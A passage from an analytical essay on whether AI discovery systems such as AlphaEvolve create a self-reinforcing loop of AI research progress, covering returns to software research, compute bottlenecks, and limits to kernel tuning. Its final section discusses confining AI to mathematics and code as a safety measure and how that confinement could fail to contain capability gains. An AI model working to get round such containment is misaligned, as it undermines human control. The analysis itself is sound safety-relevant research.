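The 9% is the least reliable of these numbers. It comes from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them four times as productive, a figure the economists consider very likely too high. They assume that Claude had almost no effect in February 2025 and spread the fourfold gain over the 16 points that Claude models have gained since. If the true gain were twofold, *r* would be about 0.28, and the 1% would grow to only 1.4%. But the effect of each extra point seems to be rising, so the average since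 early 2025 may understate the current effect. For *r* to reach 1, each point would have to add about 15% to research effort.

AlphaEvolve gets better as Gemini gets better, but almost none of that improvement comes from AlphaEvolve's own savings, because a 1% saving is only about 0.4% of a year's growth in effective compute.

### Estimates for fully automated research

Most published models of this feedback assume a future in which AI does all the research. Doubling software efficiency then doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run. The question is whether twice the research effort is enough to double efficiency again.

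Researchers measure this by the returns to software research, the number of times efficiency doubles when total research effort to date doubles. If efficiency quadruples, the returns are 2. With full automation and no other shortages, this number serves as *r* in the series, so progress accelerates if it is above 1. *r* is lower while people still do much of the research, because better software adds AI researchers but no human ones.

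Tadepalli compares a new estimate with earlier ones by Ege Erdil and colleagues, by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, and by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill:

| Estimate | Evidence | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
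| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

The central values lie on both sides of 1, and only one of the ranges excludes it. The reason is easy to see from Tadepalli's calculation:

returns = ln(yearly growth in efficiency) ÷ ln(yearly growth in research effort)

Tadepalli uses efficiency growth of 2.5× a year and measures research effort by the staff of leading laboratories, which has grown about 2.4× a year. The ratio of the logarithms of these rates is 0.92/0.86 = 1.07. With the same staff growth, software progress of 1.57× a year would give 0.5, 3× would give 1.3, and 10× would give 2.7. Disagreement about how fast software improves therefore leads directly to disagreement about feedback. Research effort is uncertain too. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* counts computing as well as staff, takes 3× a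 year for both research effort and software progress, and gets 1.

Writing for Epoch AI, Ho thinks the usual estimates contain two errors with opposite effects. Many assume software progress of 3× a year, which he considers too slow. But they also include progress attributed to researchers that came from scaling up training, since some innovations save more at larger scale. He can't tell which error is larger, though he leans toward thinking that a shortage of compute would prevent an extreme acceleration. He gives about a 15% chance to something like a 100,000-fold gain in software within a year.

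Tadepalli adds a second condition. AI has to take over the remaining human tasks quickly enough, or everyone waits for the tasks that still need people. The compute needed for each task also has to fall quickly enough, or the same chips have to cover more and more tasks. Tadepalli puts the returns for taking over tasks at 3.45, far above the threshold of 1, and the returns for efficiency at the 1.07 in the table. In simulations that vary all the inputs, both exceed 1 in 49% of cases, though Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability. The share depends heavily on how fast efficiency improves. It is zero in the fifth of cases with the slowest efficiency progress and 85% in the fifth with the fastest.

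Efficiency here means how much compute it takes to run AI researchers, not to train them. A faster inference kernel, such as the attention code that AlphaEvolve improved, could contribute to this loop directly by letting the same chips run more AI researchers. The tiling rule for Gemini's training could contribute only indirectly.

### Waiting for experiments

Tadepalli's model leaves out the compute that researchers need for experiments, and many skeptics think the need for this compute would stop the feedback. A million AI researchers could produce many ideas for better training, but the laboratory would still have to test them on its chips. *From AGI to ASI* makes the same point about digital researchers that work at superhuman speed, which also have to run larger and larger experiments and wait for the results.

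How much this matters depends on whether thinking can replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied this question using spending by OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages in those years, so if compute and researchers can replace each other, the companies should have shifted strongly toward compute.

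When wages rose by 1% relative to the price of compute, research compute per employee rose by about 2.6%. By this measure, compute and labor are good substitutes, so a laboratory with plenty of AI researchers but a fixed number of chips could keep speeding up its research.

However, a useful experiment may have to be nearly as large as the biggest current training run. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the analysis, replacing a company's raw compute with the number of such experiments it could afford. Because the largest runs have grown so fast, each near-frontier experiment has become more expensive relative to wages, even though each computing operation has become cheaper. The estimate of how well labor can replace experiments then fell to about zero. In that case, adding researchers without adding large experiments would produce no additional progress.

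The study doesn't settle which version is right. It has only 27 observations, one per company per year, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company's research compute was always one third of its training compute. A wrong but constant ratio would do little harm, but they acknowledge that the second result could be badly wrong if the ratio changed over time.

There are several replies to the bottleneck argument. Better researchers waste fewer experiments, so AI might learn more from each experiment by choosing and designing it well. AI might also get better at predicting large runs from small ones. According to Whitfill and Wu, a one-time improvement in these predictions wouldn't remove the bottleneck, but continuing improvement could. Ho adds that laboratories might find improvements that work equally well at every scale, or make progress through better data and better practice tasks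 for training. He suspects that improvements that work at every scale are hard to find, since people would otherwise have found more of them.

Others doubt the feedback for more general reasons. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) cites Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who argue that automating AI research alone probably won't accelerate AI progress. It also cites Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, who explore how software alone could accelerate progress.

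### Why kernel work runs out of room

Kernel tuning is mostly not held back by slow experiments, because an evaluator can time a kernel in seconds on a single chip. Its gains are limited instead by how much of the chip's capacity is still unused.

The ceiling makes *r* fall even if the discovery system works equally well in every round, because each round leaves less to work on. Suppose a training run takes 100 units of compute, and the system can improve parts that take 40 of those units. If it halves the compute for those parts in every round, the savings are 20 units, then 10, then 5, so *r* is 0.5. The total saving gets closer to 40 units with each round but never reaches it.

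A loop with *r* above 1 would reach the limit sooner. A run at 40% utilization can be cut by 1% about 75 times in succession before it reaches the practical limit of about 85%. Starting from 1% with *r* = 1.1, the loop would get there in 23 rounds. A new chip would bring new inefficiencies to remove, so kernels would most likely improve in spurts, one with each generation of hardware.

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, expect progress to come in spurts for a different reason. They compare an AI agent to a robot that picks apples quickly and cheaply but can't reach the top of the tree. Suppose the agent can reach 30% of the possible improvements to a piece of code. If it works long enough to find nine-tenths of those, it gets 27% of the total. If it works twice as long, it gets 29.7%. A laboratory would do better to have people look for the rest until a stronger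 model arrives, which can find improvements the first one couldn't and so gives another jump.

Results from the speedrun contest for small language models are consistent with this so far. One AI contribution replaced slow Python loops with library calls and saved about 1.2%, and another merged two GPU operations and saved about 0.9%. Muon, an optimizer that people invented during the contest, saved 21% and has since spread to much larger models. Cunningham and Shetty also give a very rough estimate of how much a March 2026 agent could add to well-optimized code before it stopped making progress. Their essay puts this at a week of professional work in one place and a month in another.

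AlphaEvolve may have a similar limit. Liu, Zhu and colleagues argue in *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) that searches like this rely only on the language model's existing knowledge and soon plateau in complex fields. Their system also looks up outside research and tests ideas from it. That could produce better results before the search plateaus, without a better model, though it wouldn't raise a kernel's maximum speed.

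In Cunningham and Shetty's model, the feedback sustains itself only if each generation of agents improves the next by more than it was improved. That depends on how many fairly simple improvements remain undiscovered. Kernel improvements take little compute to test but offer limited gains, while better training methods could offer larger gains but take more compute to test. A strong feedback loop would need many improvements that take little compute to test and still leave room for large gains. Better prompts and better software around a finished model may meet both conditions, and Cunningham and Shetty expect agents to do well in those areas, but such improvements don't make training faster.

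### Other reasons to think the gains are strategic

Even without much feedback, the gains could matter more than their size suggests, partly because kernel experts are scarce. Novikov and colleagues write that faster tuning frees these engineers for higher-level problems. If kernel tuning had occupied 2% of a laboratory's researchers and all of them moved to improving training methods, research effort on those methods would rise by about 2%. With returns near 1, the laboratory's software would eventually be about 2% more efficient, a larger gain than the 1% from the kernel.

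This calculation assumes that kernel engineers are as good at their new work as at their old work, and that they have the chips to do it. If research is limited by the chips available for experiments, moving engineers to a team that is already waiting for chips achieves little. Experts also have to write the evaluators, so the search doesn't free all of their time.

Another reason is that discovery systems haven't yet worked on most of Google's software. *From AGI to ASI* attributes past gains in algorithmic efficiency largely to many small changes that add up, and discovery systems can find such changes with little effort. The AlphaEvolve team's May 2026 review lists caches, compilers and a database among its newer targets, so the method isn't limited to one kernel. But many components take up little or none of a training run, and engineers try the most promising ones first. Gundlach and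 colleagues also conclude from their experiments that most of the past gains came from two large changes, not many small ones.

Discovery systems also improve when their language model does, so a new Gemini model could make progress on problems where the old one got stuck. But the new model starts from code that the old one has already improved. The easier savings are gone, so each model has to be enough of an improvement on the last to find another 1% saving in the same kernel.

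Finally, *r* affects whether a company can keep its lead over competitors. Whitfill and Wu quote Dario Amodei's view that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage" because AI can help to build smarter AI. If *r* is below 1, a saving that one company has and another lacks produces a lead of fixed size, about eight days in the estimate above. The lead could keep growing if *r* is above 1, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* warns that even small differences in skill between companies could then become large differences in power.

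Rivals can also copy the method. Google sells AlphaEvolve to other companies, and OpenEvolve is free. A company can keep its best kernels secret, but OpenEvolve found a leading laboratory's unpublished trick for balancing load across experts for less than $10. Secrets that can be found this cheaply are unlikely to give a company a lasting lead. A company with better models or more chips for searching would still have an advantage, but it would have had that advantage even without discovery systems.

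### AI confined to mathematics and code

One proposal for making advanced AI safer is to confine it to mathematics and code. Such a system could still speed up AI development, because kernels, optimizers and training programs are mathematics and code. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* distinguishes the narrow skills needed to improve algorithms from the broad skills that most of the economy needs, and only the narrow ones have to improve for gains to build on each other. A confined system might therefore get rapidly better at improving algorithms while staying poor at everything else. Its owner could also use the improved algorithms to train models that aren't confined.

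The measured gains are mildly reassuring about systems about as strong as AlphaEvolve. The saving was 1% in the only published case from a frontier company's own training, and Google DeepMind found no significant acceleration in its research overall. If a confined system did similar work with similar success, it would directly speed up AI progress by a matter of days.

However, AlphaEvolve isn't a confined system, because general language models with broad knowledge write its code. Its predecessor, FunSearch, is closer to the proposal because it used fairly small models trained only on code. Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve can handle important problems that FunSearch could not. But FunSearch could change only one function at a time, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from broad knowledge. A large model trained only on mathematics and code might do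 nearly as well as AlphaEvolve or much worse, and nobody has published an experiment that tests this.

The 1% is even weaker evidence about stronger systems, because *r* can change as models improve. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* points out that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. On the estimate above, *r* would pass 1 if each point of capability added 15% to research effort instead of 9%, which isn't a huge change. A strong mathematical system might also find a much better way to train, rather than more small savings. The same paper gives the example of a narrow system that, while trying to score well on benchmarks, discovers algorithms that learn from very little data and keep learning in use. Such algorithms could quickly extend progress in mathematics and code to everything else.

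If the aim is to avoid speeding up AI, the choice of tasks therefore matters more than the choice of subject. A discovery system works on whatever its evaluator scores, so its operators could refuse to run evaluators that time training kernels or train small models. That would have ruled out the tiling rule and most of Karpathy's autoresearch, but still allowed work on open conjectures. It wouldn't catch everything, because a faster way to multiply matrices can be found as pure mathematics and later turned into a kernel.
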